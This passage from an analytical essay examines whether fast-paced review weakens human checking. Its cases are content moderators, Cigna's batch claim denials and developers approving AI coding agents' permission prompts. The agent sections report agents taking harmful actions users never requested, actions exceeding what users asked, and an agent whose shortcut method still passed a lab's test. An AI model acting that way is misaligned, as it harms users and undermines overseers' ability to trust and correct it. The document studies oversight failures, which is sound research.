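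The satisfaction hypothesis is that m falls when a reviewer becomes absorbed in keeping up. At nine o'clock she may have known that a missed error could do real harm, but by eleven she cares about her count instead. Burawoy's account makes this plausible, because his operators cared a lot about a percentage. But someone else was responsible for catching errors, so Burawoy had no occasion to find out whether a man absorbed in his own output also became a worse judge of other people's. The studies by Mollick and Rothbard, Ranganathan and Benson, and Cameron also didn't measure whether players became more willing to pass faulty work.

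Accepting a fast pace could also let errors through more directly, without changing what the reviewer cares about. If she never contests a queue that allows one minute per item, she has in effect agreed to spend only a minute on each, and she will miss errors that take longer to find. Those errors pass even if m stays at 60, because she never sees enough to become suspicious. Her consent matters here only because it keeps her from asking for more time.

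An experiment could distinguish these two links. Researchers would give reviewers the same mix of good and bad items at the same speed, show only some of them a running score, and let everyone slow the queue without penalty. Reviewers who declined the extra time would be consenting to the pace in roughly Burawoy's sense. The researchers would then make some of those reviewers take the extra time. If they caught the errors they had been missing, they had only needed more time. If they still passed doubtful items, and did so more often the more they had enjoyed the score, the game would have changed what they were willing to accept.

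## Reviewing items queued by an algorithm

Content moderators decide which posts a social media platform should remove. They were checking the output of algorithms long before developers supervised coding agents. Software usually sends moderators their items, times their work and helps score it. If keeping up with a fast queue is satisfying in itself, some moderators should have noticed that satisfaction.

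### One video's path through review

Suppose a witness films police officers beating a protester and posts the 40-second clip as evidence. According to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, platforms typically check a new post against a database and publish it within seconds if nothing matches. A classifier, a program that estimates whether a post breaks a rule, then flags the clip as graphic violence. The platform may remove the clip automatically, or the clip may wait for a human moderator, often for some time because moderators are scarce.

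The clip waits as a job in a queue. *QUEST* (2021), which describes a simulation of such queues, explains that a contract can set how long a job may take from arrival to decision. The software that assigns jobs has to account for the classifier's confidence and how fast the post is spreading.

Content moderators may not be free to decline an item they are sent. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report for the German development agency, cites an expert who said that moderators could not skip any item. Two moderators interviewed for UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* could switch off the most disturbing content, but then received few or no tasks and no pay for that time.

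Next she decides whether to leave the clip up, which is her best chance to question the classifier. Her powers depend on her employer's contract with the platform. *Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) reports from interviews in India that some moderators could delete posts and ban users, while others could only tag a post with the rule it broke. Questioning the rule is harder, since the platform writes it and the moderator usually works for a contractor. Managers in Hyderabad sometimes told moderators to leave up posts the moderators wanted to remove, such as animal killings, according to a 2023 news report summarised in Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions*.

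A quality analyst may then check the moderator's decision. In *Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026), 11 TikTok workers in London described their jobs shortly before mass layoffs in August 2025. One said that disagreements with analysts had begun to count towards a "performance improvement plan", which the company used to get rid of people who scored below 90% at least three times in a row. Moderators could dispute a result, but the arguments were slow and stressful. At some companies UNI Global Union studied, a moderator who made an error had to rewatch the disturbing material until she gave the correct answer.

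Her decision may also train the classifier. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* describes a woman who reviews at least 800 flagged images and videos a day for this purpose. Moderators don't always know that their decisions are used this way. UNI Global Union found nobody whose employer had explained what the labels were for, although workers suspected that they were training AI. A moderator who doesn't know that her answers train the system has less reason to answer carefully.

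A moderator can overturn the classifier's false alarms, but however careful she is, she won't see a harmful post that the classifier missed unless somebody reports it.

### What AI has left for people

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. Up to about 5.6 million removals, or some 62,000 a day, therefore happened outside automated detection. The percentage also excludes videos that a person reviewed and decided to keep.

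Meta is moving in the same direction. In March, it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and keep people for the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police and appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled (Meta, 2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says AI was handling half of the company's content review tasks by June and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The headline overstates the plan, because the 90% refers to tasks rather than staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), based on the same report, also says the target covers only specific content formats.

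Many moderators have lost their jobs. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds in London. In Barcelona, a contractor dismissed 2,062 people that year after its contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). But AI didn't take over all of their work. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the platforms are also moving part of it elsewhere, and Gebrekidan's interviewees said much the same about TikTok.

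The moderators who remain have fewer posts to review but don't necessarily have more time for each. UNI Global Union argues that AI leaves them the cases it can't handle, which take more thought. Suppose that of every 1,000 posts, 900 need ten seconds each and 100 need 90 seconds. The average is 18 seconds. If AI takes the 900 easy ones and the company keeps its 18-second target, moderators get a fifth of the time they need for each remaining post.

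Perhaps people shouldn't be reviewing these items at all. In Meta's early tests, its newer AI systems caught twice as much banned sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Those are the company's own results for one kind of content, and Meta doesn't say how fast the reviewers were working. If they had 20 seconds a post, the tests compared AI with hurried people, who might have done better with more time.

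### About 20 seconds a post

Companies can measure exactly how long a moderator spends on each item. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the trade association TSPA, calls this review time or handling time. But the public figures are mostly targets and workers' own accounts. The last column below converts them into an average, assuming an eight-hour shift without breaks.

| Moderators | Reported workload | Average time per item |
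|---|---|---|
| Facebook contractors in India, 2019 | 2,000 posts on a busy day | 14 seconds |
| Moderators in India, 2025 | About 1,500 items a shift | 19 seconds |
| TikTok moderators in London, 2025 | 172 videos an hour | 21 seconds |
| Moderators in Colombia and Kenya, 2025 | 700 to 1,000 cases a shift | 29 to 41 seconds |

The 2019 figure is from The Star's *Some Facebook content reviewers in India complain of low pay, high pressure* (2019), and the later Indian one is from University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). The last row comes from interviews for Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a study of 113 moderators and data labellers in four countries. Workers in the study also reported having only seven to 12 seconds per case, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. The two figures can't both hold for a full eight-hour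 shift, since 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take less than three and a half hours. The seven to 12 seconds may leave out breaks and waiting, or apply only to the quickest queues. One of GIZ's experts mentioned a longer limit of 50 seconds per task.

TikTok's target gave moderators 21 seconds per video. They had to watch each video to the end, mostly at double speed, so the witness's 40-second clip would take 20 seconds and leave one second for the decision. They had a minute to look up which policy applied, but using all of it would take up the time for almost three more videos. Most videos are presumably shorter or easier than that clip, so a moderator can make up some of the time on those.

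Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 Indian moderators for *To let content be or not be* (2025), and Chatterjee watched some of them work through screen sharing. To save time, the moderators dealt first with items they could judge quickly and left complex ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators tended to remove it. One said they "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time", in an excerpt from the researchers' own article on NRI Affairs. Moderators also relied on tools that remove flagged words, because that was quicker than deciding for themselves.

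Chatterjee concluded that, as a result, harmful posts stay online and innocent ones disappear. The study didn't measure how common either mistake is. The moderators knew a better response existed but avoided it because it took two extra steps. Time pressure had therefore changed which decision they were willing to make, as well as how much they could see.

### When accuracy means agreement

Employers also set accuracy targets to stop moderators from rushing. TikTok's moderators in London had to score more than 90%, and many of the Indian moderators at least 95%. But when a post is disputed, the only answer to score against may be an auditor's opinion, in which case the score measures how often the moderator agrees with the auditor.

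Suppose every post has a right answer, either "keep" or "remove". Let r be the share of posts the moderator gets right and a the share the auditor gets right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so her score is

ra + (1 − r)(1 − a).

Suppose the auditor judges 90% of a batch of difficult posts correctly. One moderator judges every post for herself and is right 95% of the time. Another has learned to predict the auditor's answer and does so correctly 96% of the time, whether or not that answer is right.

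| Moderator | Right answers | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 90% |
| Judges for herself | 95% | 86% |
| Predicts the auditor | 87% | 96% |

The second moderator judges better than the auditor, but three such scores in a row could put her on a performance improvement plan at TikTok. The third makes more than twice as many mistakes and might earn a bonus. Even the moderator who is never wrong would miss a 95% target.

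The problem almost disappears with clearer posts. If the auditor is right 99% of the time, the moderator who judges for herself scores 94%, very close to her true accuracy. Agreement scores therefore work reasonably well for obvious violations but badly for contested posts, which AI increasingly leaves to people.

There are good reasons to measure agreement. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024), a paper on volunteer Reddit moderators, treats it as a sign that a decision fits a community's rules, and users can fairly expect consistent treatment. But agreement between two people is good evidence only if they decided independently. Once a moderator starts predicting what the auditor will decide, their agreement reveals little about the post.

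The same difficulty affects attempts to correct moderators early. iQor, an outsourcing company, advertises coaching that "flags judgment drift before it becomes a pattern". If a moderator's decisions drifted, her score would fall whether she was getting careless or had noticed that a rule no longer fit what people were posting.

Sometimes a program audits the reviewers' decisions. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator in Nairobi says disagreeing with automated quality assessments could affect her bonuses, shifts and job security. Another, from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to judge ambiguous posts about the war there. He says the system's flags hurt reviewers' scores and bonuses. He had the knowledge needed to decide whether such a post was news or incitement, which the software probably lacked, yet his pay depended on matching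 its output.

If moderators copy a system's answers to protect their scores, and those answers then train the system, its errors will look like human judgements. Its measured accuracy could rise even though it learned nothing. This could plausibly result from how these jobs work, but nobody has published evidence of how often it happens.

### What moderators say about the pace

Moderators who talk about speed mostly describe pressure. A Tunisian moderator told UNI Global Union that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year and left "no time to think". Many of the union's interviewees said productivity bonuses made up as much as half their pay. At TikTok in London, bathroom breaks lowered moderators' utilisation scores, and many moderators skipped wellness sessions because these didn't count as work.

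People who fall behind can lose their jobs. Ahmad describes how Indian contractors first warned moderators who missed targets, then moved them to simpler work and finally made them leave. Kenyan workers told AlgorithmWatch about "the bench", an unpaid wait for more work that could last months. Many can't easily complain either. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) describes non-disclosure agreements that threaten harsh penalties for speaking out, and argues that moderators should be able to question their targets.

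Moderators compete, but the competition doesn't sound much like a game. The TikTok moderator who described the disputes said that a colleague who did just 0.2% better might get a bonus instead of him. If he meant accuracy, a gap that small is mostly luck. Even if auditors checked 1,000 decisions by each of two moderators who were both about 90% accurate, chance alone would typically separate their scores by about one percentage point. Burawoy's machine operators, by contrast, enjoyed a contest whose result they could influence.

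When a moderator in Portugal complained that the evening shift had more content and fewer people, a manager replied that this was why the company put "the good workers" there. This appeal to pride in coping with the pace might work on some people, but the moderator was still complaining. GIZ was uncertain whether employers in this industry use enticements like those that ride-hailing apps use to keep drivers moving.

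When moderators express pride, it is in protecting people. Some of Ahmad's interviewees said that they guarded the world against harmful content, though their managers said so too. A TikTok worker who moved from moderation to helping users at risk of suicide found "a sense of purpose" in the new job and had sometimes seen the people he helped. He felt that this purpose got lost when "you're just tagging videos endlessly". This kind of satisfaction should make a reviewer more careful.

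The Indian moderators Chatterjee describes came closest to making out when they took quick items first, much as Roy's fellow drill operators welcomed jobs with easy rates. The operators did this partly for fun and to win free time, but the moderators were trying to meet their targets without attracting a supervisor's attention.

These accounts come mainly from unions, campaigners and researchers who study bad working conditions. These groups didn't set out to ask about enjoyment, and a moderator who enjoys racing through a queue has little reason to contact them. Working conditions also vary. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of mental health, surveyed 19 moderators in the United States, of whom 58% earned the equivalent of at least $90,000 a year and 42% worked directly for a major technology company. People in jobs like those might enjoy a fast queue more, although we can't tell from the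 survey whether they did.

Even allowing for that bias, the evidence fits the capacity route much better than the inclination route. Moderators say they have too little time and resent it, and none describes feeling absorbed and content like the developer with her 240 permission prompts. Their experience suggests that fear of a dispute or a lost bonus can raise a reviewer's criterion even if she enjoys nothing about the work.

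### Claims denied in batches

Health insurers also use software to queue decisions for people to approve, sometimes at a much faster pace than in content moderation. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx at the American insurer Cigna. An algorithm checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one that Cigna accepted for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file.

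Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They signed the denials in batches, so the average doesn't mean that anyone looked at each claim for a second. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, less than a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months. Cigna had designed a process that hardly needed the doctors, so they weren't struggling to keep up with the queue. At three minutes each, the claims would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 44 doctors working full-time for two months. In terms of Naito's inequality, the company fitted the load to its staff by cutting the review time per item to almost nothing.

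Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. It is fair to say that doctors weren't refusing urgent operations in a second, but patients could still end up with the bill. A doctor who signs without reading the file also hasn't reviewed the claim, however simple or sophisticated the program is. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so most mistakes would never have come back to the doctors who signed them.

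Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a licensed clinician, rather than an AI system alone, to decide that care isn't medically necessary. It also requires the software to take account of the patient's circumstances. The second requirement may matter more, since doctors were already signing Cigna's denials.

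In 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum followed up with a report on more ordinary case reviews at Cigna, which took minutes. Debby Day, a former medical director there, said her bosses had warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. Some colleagues kept pace by pasting in a denial that a nurse had drafted, which people inside the company called "click and close". Cigna said it expected its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently. By Day's account, she had the skill and the wish to check, but the time she spent checking lowered her productivity score.

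## How closely people check AI agents

A developer supervising AI agents is usually freer than a content moderator to stop and look, because the agent waits for her answer. If she still checks very little, lack of time is a less obvious explanation than it was for the moderators.

### Four chances to catch a mistake

Suppose she asks an agent to make a gym's billing program handle refunds. She can catch a mistake at four points:

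| Task | What she sees | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | A list of proposed steps | A step that the agent later skips |
| Answering permission prompts | One command at a time, often on a single line | What the command will do to her files |
| Watching the run | A fast-moving log of actions | The one action that matters among hundreds |
| Reviewing finished work | Changed code and test results | A refund that the program ignores |

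Most supervisors do some of these tasks and skip others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69% said they interrupted or redirected an agent when necessary, and 52% said they checked its work after it finished. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier rarely watched their agents work, possibly because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found that agents redirected halfway through a task didn't get back on track and had to be stopped and restarted.

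### What a 97% approval rate means

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't show whether users read them, because the right rate depends on how many requests deserve a refusal. If 5 of every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. A user who approves 97% would refuse 30 commands, more than she needs to, but those 30 could include all five dangerous ones or none of them.

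Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it still thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many users click through by reflex.

The approval rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. For some of these users, giving up checks on individual commands may be sensible. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to requests when the agent was working in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little harm.

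### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would stop a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed such a command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run, whatever the tester clicked.

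Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the planted command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The low refusal rate is much stronger evidence of poor checking than the 97% approval rate, because every approval of the planted command was a mistake.

Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check by default, a change it began in August 2026. It reported that this check had blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had an interest in showing that people check badly, although the sample was large and the failure rate very high.

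A more serious problem is that the testers weren't working on their own code, so they lost nothing if they let an agent delete a folder that could hold a week of a developer's work. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell whether they failed to see the danger or were reluctant to object.

The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the command. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to have answered 50 prompts before it appeared, part of the fall would reflect differences between testers rather than the effect of repetition. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

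Some evidence from real work also suggests that people miss serious mistakes by AI agents when working on their own projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. This figure isn't an error rate for human review, because flagged sessions aren't typical and an AI model graded the harm.

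### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. The rejections are also evidence that users have not stopped questioning the agent altogether.

But the developer might reject a plan that contains no mistakes, perhaps because she wants refunds to appear on a separate page. People tend to make such choices themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. When an agent asks to run a command, it is usually asking about something the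 user has already left to it.

Commands are also harder to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and displays of file changes give reviewers the most information, while most permission prompts show only a single-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Reading the prompt more slowly wouldn't reveal the danger, so the developer would have to open the file.

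That paper analysed 290 reports of problems agents had caused with people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions go through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often review succeeds.

Timing may matter too. A developer sees a plan before the work starts, when it is easy to change, but sees a permission prompt partway through, when refusing interrupts work that seems to be going well. If she enjoys her rhythm, she loses more of that enjoyment by refusing a command than by rejecting a plan. This would fit the satisfaction hypothesis, but differences in information and in who makes which decisions could explain the same gap without it.

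Close attention to a plan helps only if the agent follows it. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do. One looked at the plan and the result but said, "I don't care what it does in between."

### What people say about permission prompts

Of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which tested a new way of setting permissions, 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of them.

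People also said they checked some requests more closely than others. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% over unexpected requests. One interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete the entire C drive. This person asks agents for the reason for a deletion and, if it is good, prefers to do the deleting by hand.

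If most people checked this way, most of Anthropic's testers should have stopped the dangerous command, but 86% approved it. Perhaps people are more careful with their own files than with a vendor's. They may also overestimate how careful they are. People can only take extra care over a deletion if they notice that the prompt is about one, and those who click through without looking won't notice.

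*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. Salerno and colleagues report that participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The participants had no professional background in software, and the study was about everyday consequences such as spending money and sending messages, so the problem isn't confined to obscure commands.

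Some of the developers did feel short of time. One told Salerno and colleagues that there was no way to go through all the requests. Another could have approved each request carefully but sometimes switched the prompts off, because having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

### Code that looked fine

Unlike a permission prompt, a silent defect doesn't alert people that they have something to decide. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a controlled experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect and passed the checks.

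Participants had to pass the checks before handing over their work, but the instructions warned that a pass didn't guarantee everything was right. Participants could read and change the code, try their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when they were satisfied.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

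One task was to work out what each member owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

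| How the attempt ended | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Made no check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, participants made only general checks or none of their own. Some of them may not have wanted to look harder. In the other 14, they investigated specific risks and still failed, which looks more like a lack of skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

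Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Fixing the defect itself took time, since they had to change the code, or ask the agent to, and then check it again. The averages don't show how long participants had been looking before they became suspicious, so the figures don't establish that the extra five minutes led them to the defect.

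They also went without typing for 62% of the task when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. The researchers suggest this time may have gone to reading or thinking, though some of it could also have been spent waiting for the agent to write a correction. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish the successes from the failures, so a company couldn't use them to identify its careful reviewers.

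### How long a warning lasts

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure may briefly revive people's attention, and that a single success may be enough to make it fade. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

The 11 attempts came from six people, and two more successes would have raised their rate from 9% to 27%. The drop is also larger than a fading warning would explain. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the warning had simply worn off, the six people should have returned to about that rate. Either the correct task left them less wary than if they had seen no warning, or the difference is partly chance. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

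There is better evidence that people can improve when they learn about their own mistakes. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely than before to make an extra check, but they more often recognised what was wrong. One participant had thought all three solutions were fine. After learning that one had failed, they suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice probably accounts for part of the improvement.

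Since the participants decided when to move on, a machine's pace can't explain what they missed. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve as much effort. Another had assumed the solution was correct because the checks had passed. But in preliminary interviews with 12 other people about everyday AI use, some said they checked less when they were in a hurry. One said that someone who is really busy might not even notice they were checking less.

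### What expert checking takes

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks, so its scientists had good reason to look for silent defects. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but its final numbers were still close enough to the right answer to pass the laboratory's test.

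When the scientists examined how the agent had reached its results, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The results were right only because that fly happened to move at about the average speed. Someone who looked only at the output would have learned to trust a method that gives wrong answers when the fly is less typical.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher could spot problems by looking at a graph of the left and right legs' positions. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. An expert can check this in a few seconds, which shows that a fast check isn't necessarily careless.

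But the graph wouldn't reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, even though the lines still alternate and the program runs without an error message. To find this mistake, someone has to know it is possible and take the time to look for it.

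The records can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of American presidents. Just reading the messages would take about 29 minutes at 250 words a minute, the speed Anthropic assumed in its workforce study. A person with a map and a list could probably find the answer faster.

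These scientists weren't trying to get work done with the agents, and they examined the results afterwards, so they are a poor guide to how closely most people check. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, which Passi co-wrote, had to fit review around their own projects. They found code harder to review when they hadn't written it. Each time the agent fixed something, some felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts.

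Finished code may get less attention when AI has helped write it. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and others, which found that AI-assisted changes were merged into the main project faster than changes by people alone and received fewer recorded comments and reviews. This doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, because the AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, or the developers may have reviewed them before submitting them.

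### Why experienced users interrupt more

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the moment the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when something needs correcting instead of approving each action. This would help explain why they don't mind giving up the approval prompts.

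The company also acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so newcomers may not have changed the settings yet. Someone who approves each command can refuse one instead of interrupting, so a rise in interruptions may partly replace refusals. People who found agents unreliable may have stopped using them before reaching 750 sessions.

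Why users interrupt an agent matters as much as how often they do. Anthropic had its Claude model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is clearly a form of oversight. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these users may have been protecting their own pace rather than questioning the agent's work. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%).

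The higher interruption rate is good evidence that experienced users stay involved, but weaker evidence that they catch more errors. The records show when users stepped in, but not how often they failed to step in when they should have. The test with planted commands measured that rate.

### Which explanations fit

Selective attention best fits the difference in how people check plans and commands. People look more closely at what they want to decide for themselves and at what they can understand. That is a reasonable way to divide limited attention if dangerous commands also get a second look, but the testers' results suggest that they often don't.

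Habituation, tiredness or growing trust could explain why fewer testers stopped the dangerous command after 50 prompts. But only 17% stopped it early in a session, which habituation can't explain because repetition hadn't had much time to dull their attention. Low stakes or hard-to-read prompts probably mattered from the start.

Misplaced trust is the most likely explanation for many of the misses in *Looks Fine to Me*. Participants relied on checks they knew were incomplete, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

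These experiments give the least support to lost slack, since no system in them hurried people from one item to the next. The best support for it comes from developers' complaints about the number of prompts and from the length of the records. On Anthropic's programming interface for outside companies, people also had some part in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Neither the testers nor the Python programmers had to supervise five agents at once, so their results can't rule out that people who do so lack the time to check.

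None of these studies measured satisfaction in keeping pace. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants about their workload, their confidence and how thoroughly they had checked, but not whether they had enjoyed working quickly. A participant who hands over faulty code after six minutes, sure that it is right, looks a lot like the developer who is pleased with her 240 approvals. But the participant may have been pleased with the speed or only glad that the task was over.

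## Whether enjoying fast agent work reduces checking

Researchers have shown that people who supervise AI agents often miss serious errors, but they haven't shown that enjoying the pace makes people miss more. Developers have written a good deal about enjoying the pace, sometimes with alarm. Their accounts suggest ways pleasure could weaken checking, but tiredness, misplaced trust or lack of time could also explain most of what they describe.

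### How far the slot-machine comparison goes

In January 2026, Thomas, who works at an AI company and uses AI every day, argued that vibe coding can produce dark flow, the absorption that gambling researchers found in slot-machine players. By vibe coding she means producing large amounts of complex AI-written code, often without intending anyone to read it.

Suppose the developer asks her agent to add refunds to the gym's billing program, and ten minutes later she has 600 new lines of code. Thomas thinks a busy agent and a growing pile of code can feel rewarding in the same way as the sounds a slot machine makes after a disguised loss. The developer may not learn for weeks whether the code is any good. The agent also let her choose between several designs, which makes her feel in charge, although she might have come up with quite different ones herself.

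The comparison works best for feedback, since a silent defect looks like success. But the developer can get better feedback at any time by testing the refunds herself.

Thomas's sense of control is also partly justified. The more skilled programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more of the silent defects, whereas skill can't improve a gambler's odds. She accepts that expertise helps but finds its effect on the results hard to predict. When the effect of skill is hard to predict, people may well overestimate the control they do have.

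Output that feels like progress may contain errors that the developer should have caught, or it may work perfectly and be of no use to anyone, which wastes her time but isn't a failure of oversight. Thomas's main example, the developer Armin Ronacher, describes both problems.

Thomas also says that companies design both slot machines and language models to please their users, which can make a model flatter people. A flattered developer might check less, but probably because she trusts the agent more, which is a rival explanation to the satisfaction hypothesis.

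### What developers say about the pull of agents

Ronacher (2026), in *Agent Psychosis*, recalls spending two months prompting Claude excessively and not sleeping. He built many tools and felt great about quite a few of them, but later noticed that he wasn't using them or that they didn't work as he had expected. He thinks people can go on like this as long as nobody else looks at the code, especially if they spend their time with other enthusiasts. He writes that developers in some circles seem to compete to run as many agents as possible with almost no quality control.

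Ronacher also maintains open-source software, and he receives agent-written contributions that take a minute to generate and an hour to review. When a maintainer rejects one, the sender is often confused, because they felt good about it and meant to help. These senders nearly fit the satisfaction hypothesis, since they are pleased with work they haven't examined. But many may not know the project well enough to examine it properly, in which case they would have sent the same code however they felt about it.

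Other developers describe how hard it is to stop. Eren Celebi, an engineer at the advertising firm WPP, works late "because I can't get myself to get up from the computer", he said in LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026). Steve Yegge, who makes tools for running many agents at once, suddenly falls asleep after long sessions. Naz Avo, the founder of a software company, skipped sleep because he hadn't used up his daily AI allowance, according to LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026). In the same article, another founder, Bhavin Sheth, says he used to stop when he got stuck and now keeps moving.

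Sheth's remark suggests that oversight can erode even when a programmer doesn't enjoy working with an agent. A programmer who got stuck had to stop and look at her work again, and might notice other problems. If the agent gets her past every obstacle, she loses those unplanned checks.

Few of these developers discuss checking directly. Celebi says that when Claude uses a code library he doesn't know, he can no longer debug his own program and has to ask the AI for answers, which is mainly a loss of understanding. Avo eventually made himself close his laptop at six and found the next day that he was making much better decisions, though a good night's sleep could explain that.

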